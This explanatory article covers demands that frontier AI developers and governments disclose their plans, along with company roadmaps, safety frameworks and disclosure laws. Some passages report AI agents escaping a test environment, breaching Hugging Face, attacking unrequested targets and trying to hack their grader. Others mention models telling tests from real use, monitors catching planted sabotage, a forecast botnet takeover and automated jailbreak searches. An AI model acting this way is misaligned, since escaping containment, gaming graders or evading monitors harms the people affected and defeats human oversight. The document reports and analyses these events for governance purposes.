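# Disclosing AI plans: transparency obligations for AI developers and governments, and public expert dialogue

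## What are AI developers and governments being asked to disclose, and why?

Supporters of disclosing AI plans want the companies and governments that build the most capable AI systems to tell outsiders what they intend to do before they do it, and they want experts to examine those intentions in public. An AI plan is a statement of what a developer or government intends to build or do with AI, by when, under what safety conditions, and who decides.

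The systems in question are frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. They write software, answer expert-level questions in science and law, and increasingly work through long tasks on a computer with little supervision. Few organisations can afford to build one. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment with advisers from more than 30 countries and international organisations, puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of US dollars. The best-known frontier developers are OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (which makes Claude), Google (which owns the laboratory Google DeepMind), Meta, and Elon Musk's xAI. Lawmakers who need a more precise definition than "most capable" have tended to use the amount of computation that went into training. Several US laws apply to models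 trained with more than 10^26 operations, a threshold President Biden had already used in an executive order.

Governments buy AI for their own use, test companies' models, and could train frontier models themselves. In the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order of June 2026, President Trump took credit for speeding up AI adoption across government as well as industry. Under the same order, companies may voluntarily give federal officials access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), opposes a halt to AI development partly because authoritarian states might then build the technology first.

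### What there is to disclose, and to whom

A developer holds three kinds of information that outsiders might want: product facts, records, and plans. Product facts cover a model's abilities, the data and computing power used to build it, and the uses its developer permits. Records include safety-test results and past incidents. Plans include the next training run, a release date, and the conditions under which the company would stop.

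Outsiders have to check each kind differently. Anyone with access to a released model can test a claim about its abilities, and an incident usually leaves traces in someone's computer logs. Outsiders can inspect little of a plan until its date arrives, and whoever made it can change it before then without having lied. Anthropic's charter, for example, once included a pledge to halt development of its models if it failed to control their risks. The company had removed the pledge by September 2026, according to The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026).

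Companies have not always disclosed even the facts about their products on time. Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* reports that Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before publishing its safety-test results, and that OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, the document that reports a model's tests, risks and safeguards. The article also gathered what experts wanted from companies at the time. They asked for test results detailed enough for outsiders to judge a safety claim, and for legal protection of employees who report violations or extreme risks. Their one request about plans was for the companies' own projections of risk over the coming months and years.

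Disclosures also have four possible audiences. The public can argue, vote and change what it buys. Regulators can keep information confidential and, where the law allows, issue orders. Third-party evaluators, which are organisations independent of the developer that test its models or examine its claims, can check whether a disclosure is true. Some of them, called embedded evaluators, do this from inside the company with roughly an employee's access. Rival developers can copy safety measures or products. Publication makes information available to all four audiences, including rivals. Regulatory reporting, in which a company informs a public authority that may keep the information confidential, can limit it to the regulator.

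*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung et al., 2024) sets out in some detail which information should go to whom. Its ten authors came from universities, policy institutes and Google DeepMind. The reporting it proposes is meant to make people aware of risks from frontier models, push developers towards better safety practices, and give policymakers enough information about the technology to regulate it. Existing collections of reports did not meet these aims. The AI Incident Database, for example, held more than 2,000 reports of harm from deployed systems but did not track near misses or risks that developers anticipated.

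| Category | Content | Recipients |
|---|---|---|
| Development and deployment | Technical reports on current systems; current and upcoming training runs; current and anticipated uses | Government only |
| Risks and harms | Results of safety tests before and after release; incidents and near misses; evidence of dangerous capabilities, such as deception or help with weapons | Government, participating developers, independent experts |
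| Mitigations | Methods for making models behave as intended; safeguards against misuse; security standards, screening and audits, including cases where they failed | Government, participating developers, independent experts |

The right-hand column does not include the general public. Details of upcoming training runs and anticipated uses, which are the entries closest to plans, go to the narrowest audience because Kolt and colleagues regard information about development as commercially sensitive. The demand that companies publish their plans therefore goes well beyond this scheme, in the area where Kolt and colleagues are most cautious.

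Under a reciprocity rule, only developers that contribute information would receive any. This would give a company a reason to join and stop others from free-riding on what it discloses. In 2024, Kolt and colleagues predicted two effects on behaviour. A developer could revise its own safety policy after reading about a danger that another had found, and a duty to report test results might deter companies from rushing, since outside experts would examine their claims.

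They acknowledged that the categories overlap, since a description of a technique for making a model safer often also describes how to make it more capable, and they offered no precise rule for telling the two apart. They also said that a government recipient would need the security to protect the information, the expertise to understand it, the legal authority to act on it and enough independence to act impartially, a combination that governments had yet to develop. Aviation regulators, by contrast, can already carry out sweeping inspections of new aircraft technology.

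So far, campaigners are asking the US government to publish its framework for testing frontier models, a more modest request than asking for a plan. The White House finished the framework by the beginning of August 2026 and kept it confidential. CBS News reported in September that neither officials nor companies had to release the results of a review or say whether they had taken part in one. In *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) and 27 other organisations, from the Center for American Progress on the left to Americans for Prosperity on the right, asked Trump to publish the framework's standards, requirements, structure and operational details. They argued that officials who see a model before anyone else also have the power to deny the public access to it. They added that a framework known only to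 the largest companies puts smaller and open-source developers at a disadvantage, and that Congress was trying to write law on frontier AI without having seen the framework.

The signatories accepted that officials might withhold some portions for national security. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) suggested publishing the AI capabilities that trigger a review while keeping the methods of assessment classified. US export-control officials have taken this approach for decades, publishing thresholds such as the bit length at which encryption falls under the rules but keeping their assessment methods classified. Both requests concern how the government handles other people's models, which is a smaller demand than asking what it intends to do with AI itself.

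### Why the demand grew in 2026

In the summer of 2026, developers began to say that AI was speeding up AI development. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that progress had become drastically faster since roughly that summer, mainly because of AI research automation, the use of AI systems to build better ones. This process becomes recursive self-improvement if each new system goes on to improve its successor. Much of this work is internal deployment, a developer's use of a model within the company, often before any public release. A rule that takes effect when a model is released can therefore miss it.

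In July, some 700 autonomous agents built by OpenAI escaped an isolated test environment and breached Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models (Khaleej Times, *'Gambling with our lives'*, 2026). The agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the "grader" that scored their performance. Amodei said that similar but less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. According to Nolan's *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (2026), both companies took steps to pause training while they investigated. The same month, more than 1,300 employees of frontier developers signed a letter calling for tools to deliberately slow automated AI development.

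In early September Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years researching how to train models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned with a long public post. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that executives who sounded sensible in the press expressed fear in private. Such resignations had happened before, but Nolan observed that this time two people still at Anthropic backed parts of the account under their own names. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's work on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10 percent. He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and was not clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks, writing in a personal capacity, said that more senior employees were more concerned.

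Three people's testimony cannot establish what a whole industry believes, but Hubinger's remark illustrates what a disclosure rule might reveal. A company's head of alignment science thought a central plan was missing, and the public found out because a colleague had quit.

Days later Amodei called on the industry to slow down and committed Anthropic to admitting embedded evaluators. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed and promised to do the same, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Musk also endorsed the call, but said that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could withhold newly developed capabilities from public deployment. If they did, the public would see less of the most advanced AI, because companies publish system cards when they release models.

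According to The Indian Express' *Let AI safety catch up*, Trump replied that the dangers "won't happen" and that the United States must keep its lead over China. But by the end of September he had signed an accord with six AI companies on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The accord is voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

### The argument for disclosing plans

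Supporters of disclosure rarely set their case out in steps. Reconstructed, it has four premises.

1. Decisions about frontier AI affect everyone. In a 2022 survey by the research group AI Impacts, the typical machine-learning researcher gave a 5 percent chance that AI advances would cause human extinction or something similarly severe, and one need not believe in extinction to think that a large cyberattack would reach people who never chose to use the product. The premise would fail if the harms of a frontier model fell only on its maker and its customers, who could settle them by contract.

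2. The information lies with a few companies and officials. Bengio and colleagues observe that developers have incentives to keep important information proprietary, and the US testing framework shows officials doing the same. Outsiders who could infer the plans for themselves, say from data-centre construction and hiring, would have no need of disclosure.

3. Outsiders cannot contest what they cannot see. The AI governance researchers Daniel Kokotajlo and Dean Ball, whom Transformer quoted, held that deliberate regulation is impossible while the public and even many experts have no idea what companies are building. A trustworthy regulator with confidential access would defeat this premise, since it could contest plans on everyone else's behalf.

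4. Disclosure after the fact may come too late to matter. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI told reporters, at a briefing about a mathematical result, that it had begun training a significantly more powerful model on 28 August; nobody outside could have objected beforehand to a run they first heard of eleven days in. If the harms of AI turn out to be survivable and leave time to regulate afterwards, as Britain regulated drugs after the thalidomide disaster, then reports after the fact would be enough.

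The conclusion is that developers and governments should disclose their plans while outsiders can still change them. Of the four premises, the one about concentrated information is the best supported, since companies and officials are open about keeping things confidential. The fourth is the hardest to settle because it depends on how bad the first serious accident will be.

The argument has a gap at the third point. Together, the premises support disclosure to somebody able to object, but they don't by themselves support publication. Advocates of publication usually fill the gap by arguing that the alternatives can't be trusted. A regulator can only stand in for the public if it is independent and takes the danger seriously, and in 2026 the US officials best placed to examine frontier models answered to a president who had dismissed the danger.

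Distrust of the companies is another reason to ask for disclosure. The Irish Times' *‘I told you so’ will be too late*, a column from the Financial Times, lists the motives cynics suspected behind the September appeals: escaping a hugely costly race, forming a cosy cartel with captured regulators, or forestalling outside regulation. The column still supports a slowdown, and The Indian Express called the motives beside the point. They matter somewhat more for disclosure, because a company that wants a cartel may issue the same appeal as one that fears a catastrophe. Outsiders could hold either company to a published plan with dates and conditions.

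Some people accept the reasons for transparency but think transparency alone is too weak. Amodei argued in June 2026 that the transparency laws his company had supported in California, New York and Illinois were no longer enough, and that frontier models should have to pass technical testing, much as airplanes do under the Federal Aviation Administration. By November he was proposing legislation that would also limit the speed of development. By contrast, Peter Wildeford, co-founder of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, had recommended transparency because companies would not be told what they have to do. The two positions are compatible, because an agency that certifies models or limits how fast companies improve them would need to know what the companies are about to build.

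### The evidence dilemma

People who disagree about how dangerous AI is can still agree on disclosure because of what Bengio and colleagues call the evidence dilemma. AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their risks arrives slowly and is hard to assess. A government that acts early, on thin evidence, may entrench ineffective or harmful rules, but waiting for conclusive evidence leaves society exposed. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) reproduces a starker description of the danger of waiting from a previous edition of the international assessment, which says that a sudden leap in capabilities could make it impossible to mitigate the risk.

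A duty to disclose seems a low-burden way to act early, since it forbids nothing. If the danger proves imaginary, society has lost some time on paperwork and perhaps some commercial secrets. If the danger is real, policymakers learn sooner where to look, and plans are particularly useful for this because they come first. For example, if a company tells a health ministry in spring that it expects its autumn model to give novices real help with pathogens, the ministry has half a year to prepare, instead of finding out from a system card on the day of release.

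Better disclosure would only partly resolve the dilemma, because developers do not know everything that matters. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap" in which pre-release tests do not reliably predict how a model will perform or what risks it will pose in the world. Models have also become more likely to distinguish tests from real use. Even if a company published all its results, policymakers could still have limited evidence.

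The evidence also goes out of date quickly. Bengio and colleagues, drawing on work published before December 2025, judged that AI systems at the time lacked the capabilities for loss of control, meaning AI operating outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. About seven months later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. That incident hurt no one and did little economic damage, so it hardly meets the definition. But Amodei feared that within six to twelve months, a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers, causing perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. How seriously to take that forecast depends a good deal on models that the companies had not yet released and that outsiders knew very little about.

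## What would a useful AI plan say, and what have companies published?

People were asking AI companies to publish their plans well before the alarms of 2026. In 2022 OpenAI posted a short account of how it hoped to align its future systems, largely by having AI models help with the alignment research. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), disagreed with the approach. They praised OpenAI anyway, because it had a plan and had told people what it was. Rob, in *A challenge for AGI organizations, and a challenge for readers*, wrote up the point on their behalf and challenged Anthropic and DeepMind to do the same. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work.)

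MIRI's main reason for wanting written plans was that writing one forces an organisation to put its crucial assumptions in one place, where its own staff can spot contradictions and work out what has to change when new evidence arrives. Publishing the plan also lets other researchers argue about it, and laboratories may compete to have the most sensible one. Yudkowsky's impression was that Anthropic and DeepMind had no plan, not even a secret one. Soares guessed that individuals there held pieces of plans but had never agreed on one. According to the post, neither had checked with the companies.

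They would have let a plan include branches for questions the company expected to settle later and be vague about details that might help others build more capable AI. They ruled out a plan to build AGI first and trust conscientious people to handle it well.

One reader went further than the challenge, arguing that OpenAI's account rested on unlisted assumptions, such as that a badly aligned system would give clear warning before doing anything irreversible. The reader wanted OpenAI to state its assumptions, publish predictions that could prove them wrong, and set up a procedure that would force a change of course if they failed. The reader also asked whether the whole company had endorsed the plan, or only an alignment team with no power over the rest of it. When another reader asked for MIRI's own plan, Rob answered that MIRI didn't have one for solving alignment, and that the need was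 greatest at organisations trying to build AGI.

In 2023 the same community made a narrower request. It asked the leaders of the big laboratories, who had said that AI might kill everyone and that they did not yet know how to control it, to explain why they were building it anyway. Leaders usually justified this by pointing to their circumstances, for instance that somebody less careful would otherwise get there first. A company that relies on such a circumstance should be able to name the specific, verifiable observations that would make it consider stopping. Some people worried that a laboratory that published an estimate of a 10 percent chance of killing a billion people would lose customers to a competitor that called the subject fearmongering. Others doubted this, since chief executives had already given alarming figures in interviews without any obvious loss of business.

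Dean Ball and Daniel Kokotajlo had disagreed about a failed California AI bill but found more common ground than they expected. *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024), which they wrote for TIME, proposes four measures that governments could impose or companies could adopt voluntarily.

- Developers would tell the public when they first observed a major new capability in a model, as their own safety plans define one. They would not have to reveal how they achieved it, and a government institute could make the announcement without naming the company. Otherwise a few companies and senior officials might be the only people who knew that a system of world-changing ability existed, a concentration of power that Ball and Kokotajlo thought incompatible with republican government.
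- Developers would publish the goals and principles they train their models to follow. Users could then distinguish a fault from intended behaviour, and more readers would mean that somebody noticed problems sooner. Ball and Kokotajlo's weightiest reason was democratic: people should know what principles guide systems that are entering the economy and the state.
- Developers would publish their safety cases, which are arguments that a system will do what its makers intend or at least won't cause a catastrophe. Companies could redact trade secrets, and no regulator would have to approve the argument. The purpose was to let scientists and the public find holes in it.
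- Employees who reported violations of the law or extreme risks would have legal protection, so that somebody could hold a company to the law and to its own commitments.

None of these measures would require a company to disclose what it intends to build next. The capability notice comes closest, since it could reach the public months before a release, but the capability would already exist by then. Each company also sets its own threshold for giving notice, so a company that dislikes making announcements can set it high.

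### The parts of a checkable plan

Together, these proposals cover most of what an outsider needs to hold a developer to its plan. MIRI's challenge covers the goal and the assumptions behind it. The 2023 request adds the conditions for stopping, and Ball and Kokotajlo add a standard to measure against and an argument for safety. One reader asked who had endorsed OpenAI's plan, which points to the need to name a decision-maker. Nobody asked for dates, but without them no one can say when a plan has failed.

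| Part | What the developer states | What goes wrong if it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | The system or ability it intends to build | Critics cannot tell which objections apply |
| Date | When it expects to get there | The plan can never be late |
| Measure of success | The test, the passing score and who runs it | The developer can announce success on any evidence it likes |
| Safety condition | What has to be true before the next step | "Responsibly" fits whatever the developer does |
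| Stopping condition | What would halt the work, which work halts, and what would allow it to resume | Staff and computers may simply move to another model |
| Who decides | The office responsible, and who can overrule it | Nobody answers for the decision |

An invented example shows the difference these parts make. Suppose a company promises to "automate AI research responsibly, and slow down if safety requires it". It is hard to think of an event that would prove the company had broken its word. A checkable version, also invented, might read:

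> By 30 June 2027 we intend to have a system that completes, without human help, half of the research tasks that take our staff three working days. An outside evaluator will draw 200 such tasks at random from the previous quarter's work and grade the results. We will not let the system change the code that trains its successors until our monitors have caught at least 95 of 100 acts of sabotage that the evaluator plants. If they catch fewer, or if the system escapes its test environment, we will halt all training of models in its class within 24 hours, announce the halt within a week, and resume only after the monitors pass a new test. Our head of safety makes these decisions. Only the board can overturn them, and it will publish its vote.

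Outsiders could check some of this now, such as whether the company's rules give the head of safety that power, and could check the research score in July 2027. More usefully, they could raise objections right away. A statistician might point out that catching 95 of 100 planted sabotage attempts is consistent with a true miss rate of about 2 to 11 percent, which is poor protection against a system with thousands of opportunities. A security researcher might doubt that planted sabotage resembles real sabotage.

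A plan can therefore be easy to check and still be bad, as MIRI thought OpenAI's 2022 approach was. A company might also need to change its plan. It can move a deadline in good faith if it keeps the old version public and explains the change, but quietly replacing the page would defeat the purpose of publishing the plan.

### OpenAI's dated goals

In an October 2025 livestream, Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, set goals of having an automated AI research intern by September 2026 and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. Altman said they might "totally fail" but that the potential impact was so great that openness was in the public interest, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push*. Asked when AGI would arrive, he said the term had become overloaded and that OpenAI would define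 what an automated researcher meant instead, TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed* reported.

In *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 6 September, in the month it had named, OpenAI announced that it had reached the intern goal "according to our measurements". It defined an intern as a system that works under people's direction and can complete clearly specified research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. According to The Decoder's account of the original presentation, the intern was to accelerate human research significantly. A system could fit the first description but not the second, because an agent that finishes a three-day task might still save little time if people have to set it up and check its work. OpenAI supported its announcement with figures on its researchers' use of agents, but its own staff had collected them.

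This record is decent on the goal and the date, middling on the measure of success, and thinner on the other parts. OpenAI wrote that it would respond to an "unacceptable safety risk" by slowing or stopping where necessary, but it did not define that level of risk or name the person who would judge it. It set a goal of March 2028 for an automated researcher, but admitted that it did not yet know how to get safely to full recursive self-improvement, which such a researcher might set off.

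In his own essay, published at the same time, Pachocki wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer, and he hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common. Yet his strongest argument for training much smarter models quickly was the need to build defences against dangerous AI. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, called this argument circular and thought OpenAI had not entirely resolved the circularity. To set a stopping condition, OpenAI would have to resolve it by stating at what point the danger of continuing outweighs the need for better defences.

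OpenAI's account of its summer also shows why a stopping condition has to specify which work stops. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, the company paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on the newest models it meant to deploy. On 7 August, it tightened security rules for one of them, Astra, because of early evidence that the model might have critical hacking abilities. Over the following week, the computing power used for this kind of training on Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2 percent. The amount that went to other models rose by 17.2 percent, making up for about 85 percent of the drop, as researchers found other uses for the machines. Nobody outside could have worked this out, and OpenAI deserves credit for publishing it. But a reader told only that OpenAI was restricting its most dangerous model might have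 imagined a much larger slowdown.

The two goals also gave outsiders no warning of particular training runs, including the one OpenAI began on 28 August for a significantly more powerful model.

### Anthropic's roadmap and its lost pledge

Anthropic has published more detailed plans than OpenAI, but most of them concern how it will guard its systems. They contain little about what it will build and when.

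Anthropic's main safety document is its Responsible Scaling Policy, first issued in September 2023. It became a model for eleven other companies' safety frameworks and for several laws. The original version made if-then commitments. If a model could, for example, help people make biological weapons, Anthropic had to have a specified level of safeguards in place, and it would pause development and deployment if it couldn't do so in time. Anthropic dropped this pledge in version 3.0, on 24 February 2026.

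The old pledge was a real stopping condition, but a weaker one than many people believed. Anthropic had left the safeguards for its more advanced levels largely undefined. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, GovAI researchers Williams and Freund also point to a footnote that allowed the company to relax its safeguards if competitors were not adopting similar ones. They fault Anthropic for letting the public think the pledge was binding.

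In its place, Anthropic introduced risk reports, which it publishes every three to six months, and a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals for security, safeguards against misuse, alignment and policy. Anthropic (2026) called the goals "nonbinding but publicly-declared" and promised to grade its progress openly. It hoped that public deadlines would push departments with other priorities to cooperate, and that other developers would publish roadmaps too. As of 19 October 2026, the goals stood as follows.

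| Goal | Target date | Position on 19 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Start ambitious "moonshot" security projects | 1 April 2026 to start; 30 September for first results, moved from 15 May for part of the work | Two prototypes built; Anthropic considers the goals broadly achieved |
| Report on how long to keep customers' data | 1 April 2026 | Finished on 29 March; Anthropic then decided against a follow-up goal |
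| Policy proposals for governments | 1 July 2026 | Met, in Anthropic's view, by a framework it had published by 8 July |
| Checks that Claude's training follows its published constitution | 1 October 2026 | Retired |
| Automated search for ways around safeguards | 1 January 2027 | Completed early |
| Automated investigation of attacks | 1 January 2027 | Open |
| Central records of all critical AI development, with AI analysis | 1 January 2027 | Open |
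| Broad strengthening of security | 1 July 2027 | Open, with two new areas |
| Proposal on embedded evaluators | 15 December 2026 | New |
| Policy options for controlling the pace of AI development | 15 January 2027 | New |

Anthropic assesses its own progress on its roadmap. *Previous goals* (2026), its archive of goals that have left the roadmap, lists each goal's original wording, its target date, usually how confident the company was, and what happened. The company's risk reports must also discuss changes to the roadmap and any goals it failed to meet.

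The automated search for ways around safeguards shows the system working well. Anthropic had committed to building a method that found more of them than all the participants in its bug bounties, which pay outsiders for getting past its defences. It then tested the method against the bounty submissions on eight questions about biological weapons, each with three generations of the filters that block dangerous answers. The automated method beat the best human submission in 23 of the 24 combinations and tied in the other. It took a day or two, while the bounties had taken weeks or months. So far, outsiders have only Anthropic's own report of the result, but they know what the company set out to do and what it counted as success.

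The constitution goal is harder to grade. Claude's constitution is Anthropic's public statement of the character and principles it wants the model to have. Anthropic kept the constitution up to date and included interpretability research, which examines a model's inner workings, in its assessments. It tested its own arguments for the model's alignment less extensively than it had intended. It also began checking samples of its training data against the constitution, but stopped doing so routinely because the checks found nothing that existing reviews had missed. On 19 October, 18 days after the target date, Anthropic retired the goal "in its current form" while it considered which alignment goals would be most effective.

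There may be good reasons for each of these choices. But Anthropic (2026) had promised to avoid making goals less ambitious merely because it couldn't carry them out, and readers of the update can't tell how far that happened here. The change also left alignment as the only one of the four areas without a dated goal, about six weeks after the company's head of alignment had admitted that it lacked a plan for aligning superintelligence. The only commitment left in that area is to update the public constitution within 90 days of deploying a model trained on a new version.

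#### The argument over version 3

Critics accept that the roadmap is informative but object to losing the commitments it replaced. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, objected that the goals are public without being commitments, and that Anthropic promises to make good arguments for safety while deciding for itself what a good argument is. He concluded in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that almost no meaningful commitments about model releases remained. Williams and Freund worry about the loss of a public alarm. People would have noticed if Anthropic had paused, or openly broken a promise to pause. A risk report in which Anthropic calls the danger unacceptable and then justifies going ahead would attract far less attention. They also fear that other companies will copy the weaker commitments without the added transparency.

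Anthropic's reply draws on its experience with the old policy. It had expected models to cross clear thresholds, but instead found itself in what it calls a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but this did not establish that the risk was high. A longer laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and such trials take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they end. Governments had meanwhile moved slowly, and the strictest safeguards looked impossible for one company to build. Anthropic cites a report by the research organisation RAND, which judged security against the most capable states to be "currently not possible". The company could have defined its higher safety levels loosely enough to be sure of meeting them, but thought that this would go against the purpose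 of the policy.

Anthropic also argues that if a careful developer pauses while others carry on, the least careful ones set the pace and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3, adds that the old rules gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because admitting it would have triggered expensive safeguards or a pause.

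Williams and Freund were hostile to the change at first but came to mildly favour it, because they think an honest account of constraints is better than a promise nobody will keep. That seems right about the old pledge, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic replaced it with so few firm promises. Williams and Freund suggest two that the company could keep whatever its competitors did: minimum staffing or spending for the roadmap goals, and board approval before it deploys any model above a certain level of capability. Neither would put Anthropic far behind in a race.

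Some stopping conditions survive in an appendix to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now at version 3.4. They apply only to "highly capable" models, and Anthropic will delay development in two situations:

- It has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It will then hold back until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
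- It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument. It will then hold back until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

In other cases, Anthropic remains free to pause and writes that it would "strongly consider" doing so, but outsiders cannot test this intention.

Both conditions depend on facts about other companies, and Anthropic concedes that it will often not know enough to tell whether they apply. This is one of the better arguments for making every developer disclose its plans, because a promise like "we will wait if they are careful" has no effect while each company keeps its precautions and schedule secret.

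"Highly capable" has also been hard to define. A model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if automation doubles the pace of AI progress. Doubling means two years' progress in one, so if AI normally improves ninefold in a year by some measure, it would have to improve 81-fold (9 × 9) to meet the threshold. Anthropic reworded this definition in April and again in July. Under the July wording, a steady pace does not count, even if progress would have collapsed without AI's help. A company could therefore rely heavily on AI to do its research and still be below the threshold.

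Anthropic is more specific than OpenAI about who decides. Its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer approve each risk report and the decisions based on it. If their case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that other companies' systems already pose, they also need explicit approval from the board and from the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose the board's members.

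### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

The other three large American developers have published safety frameworks, partly because deadlines under American and European law were approaching. A framework describes how a company will respond if a model turns out to be dangerous. Even a thorough one need not include the first two parts of a plan, which are what the company intends to build and when.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) compares companies using evidence up to 3 June. Google DeepMind had extended its framework to cover manipulation, misalignment and internal deployment, but the reviewers still could not tell which internal body could halt a deployment without the executives' agreement. Meta had added detail on how it identifies risks and included provisions on loss of control, but it needed measurable thresholds and a way to audit its compliance. At xAI, the reviewers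 found no procedure linking a breach of the company's thresholds to a decision about deployment, no test data on AI's ability to do AI research, and no evidence of a meaningful safety team. To make their plans checkable, Google DeepMind would need to specify who decides, Meta what it measures, and xAI when it would stop.

The institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, asked seven researchers and governance experts to grade nine companies on 37 indicators. It averaged their grades and kept the individual grades confidential. No grade covers plans alone. The closest is "existential safety", which combines a company's strategy for avoiding catastrophe with its internal monitoring, its technical safety research and its support for outside researchers.

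| Company | Overall | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | D |
| Meta | D+ | C- | F |
| xAI | F | D | F |

The four companies outside this table all failed on existential safety: Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek from China, and Mistral from France. No company got better than a D in that category in the previous edition either. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, told Fortune (2025) that companies openly pursuing superintelligence lacked a plan for managing it safely, and that the reviewers had found this "kind of jarring".

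These grades are expert opinions, and a panel with other views might have marked more generously. David Krueger, one of the seven experts, called the lack of progress towards credible safety plans "scandalous" in a comment the Future of Life Institute published with the results. Some indicators also have little to do with disclosure. A company's grade for sharing information depends partly on whether it answered the institute's survey and whether it endorsed a 2025 statement on superintelligence. The specific findings are more useful than the grades because readers can check them, for example by looking for a measurable threshold in a company's framework.

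One of those findings is that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, like Anthropic, had weakened or cancelled pledges to pause on their own if their models approached dangerous limits. Around the same time, Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause. Each made its support conditional on other companies, in China as well as the United States, stopping at the same time under terms that everyone could verify. None specified what would trigger or end the pause, or who would judge.

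## What does the law make AI companies disclose?

Since January 2026, California has required the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework, and it can fine them for not following it. New York will impose similar duties on 1 January 2027. A law in Illinois takes effect the same day, though companies have until 2028 to meet its main requirements. The European Union started earlier, in August 2025, and can impose much larger fines. All four require companies to explain how they manage severe risks. Companies have to disclose far less about what they plan to build, and nearly all of that goes confidentially to European officials.

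### "Trust but verify"

The American laws date back to September 2024, when California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, the bill that Ball and Kokotajlo had disagreed about, and asked a group of experts for a better approach. The experts published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025 and based their recommendations on the principle of "trust but verify".

*Trust but Verify*, a study by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains the logic of disclosure laws. Companies have much of the relevant expertise, so the state lets them design their own precautions and requires them to disclose the supporting evidence. Public bodies then check the companies' claims. The disclosures also give legislators information on which to base later laws, which is how supporters hope to ease the evidence dilemma.

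California's legislature turned the recommendations into the *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (SB 53) in 2025. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, SB 53 sets no particular standards and only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks. A company with weak precautions could therefore comply by describing them honestly and following them. The law firm Akerman found that neither California nor New York yet had a clear mechanism for verifying that a developer follows its own framework.

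*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey's comparison of the three state laws for the American Enterprise Institute, reasonably argues that compulsory transparency is the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow. A rule that specified which tests to run in 2025 might well have been useless by 2026, but a duty to describe one's tests doesn't go out of date in the same way.

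### The four regimes compared

New York and Illinois borrowed heavily from California. The three laws have nearly identical definitions, requirements and enforcement, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. In *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*, Dunne (2026) thinks the coordination was intentional. All three laws define a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident has to involve a model that gives expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades its developer's or user's control.

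The EU's AI Act imposes duties on anyone who supplies general-purpose models in Europe, and heavier duties on those whose models pose a "systemic risk". According to DLA Piper (2025), the Act presumes such a risk when training a model takes more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) sets out in more detail how to meet these duties. Signing the Code is voluntary, and Meta declined to in 2025, but a company that signs can use it to show that it complies with the Act.

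| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) | EU (AI Act and Code) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 1 January 2028 | August 2025; fines possible from August 2026 |
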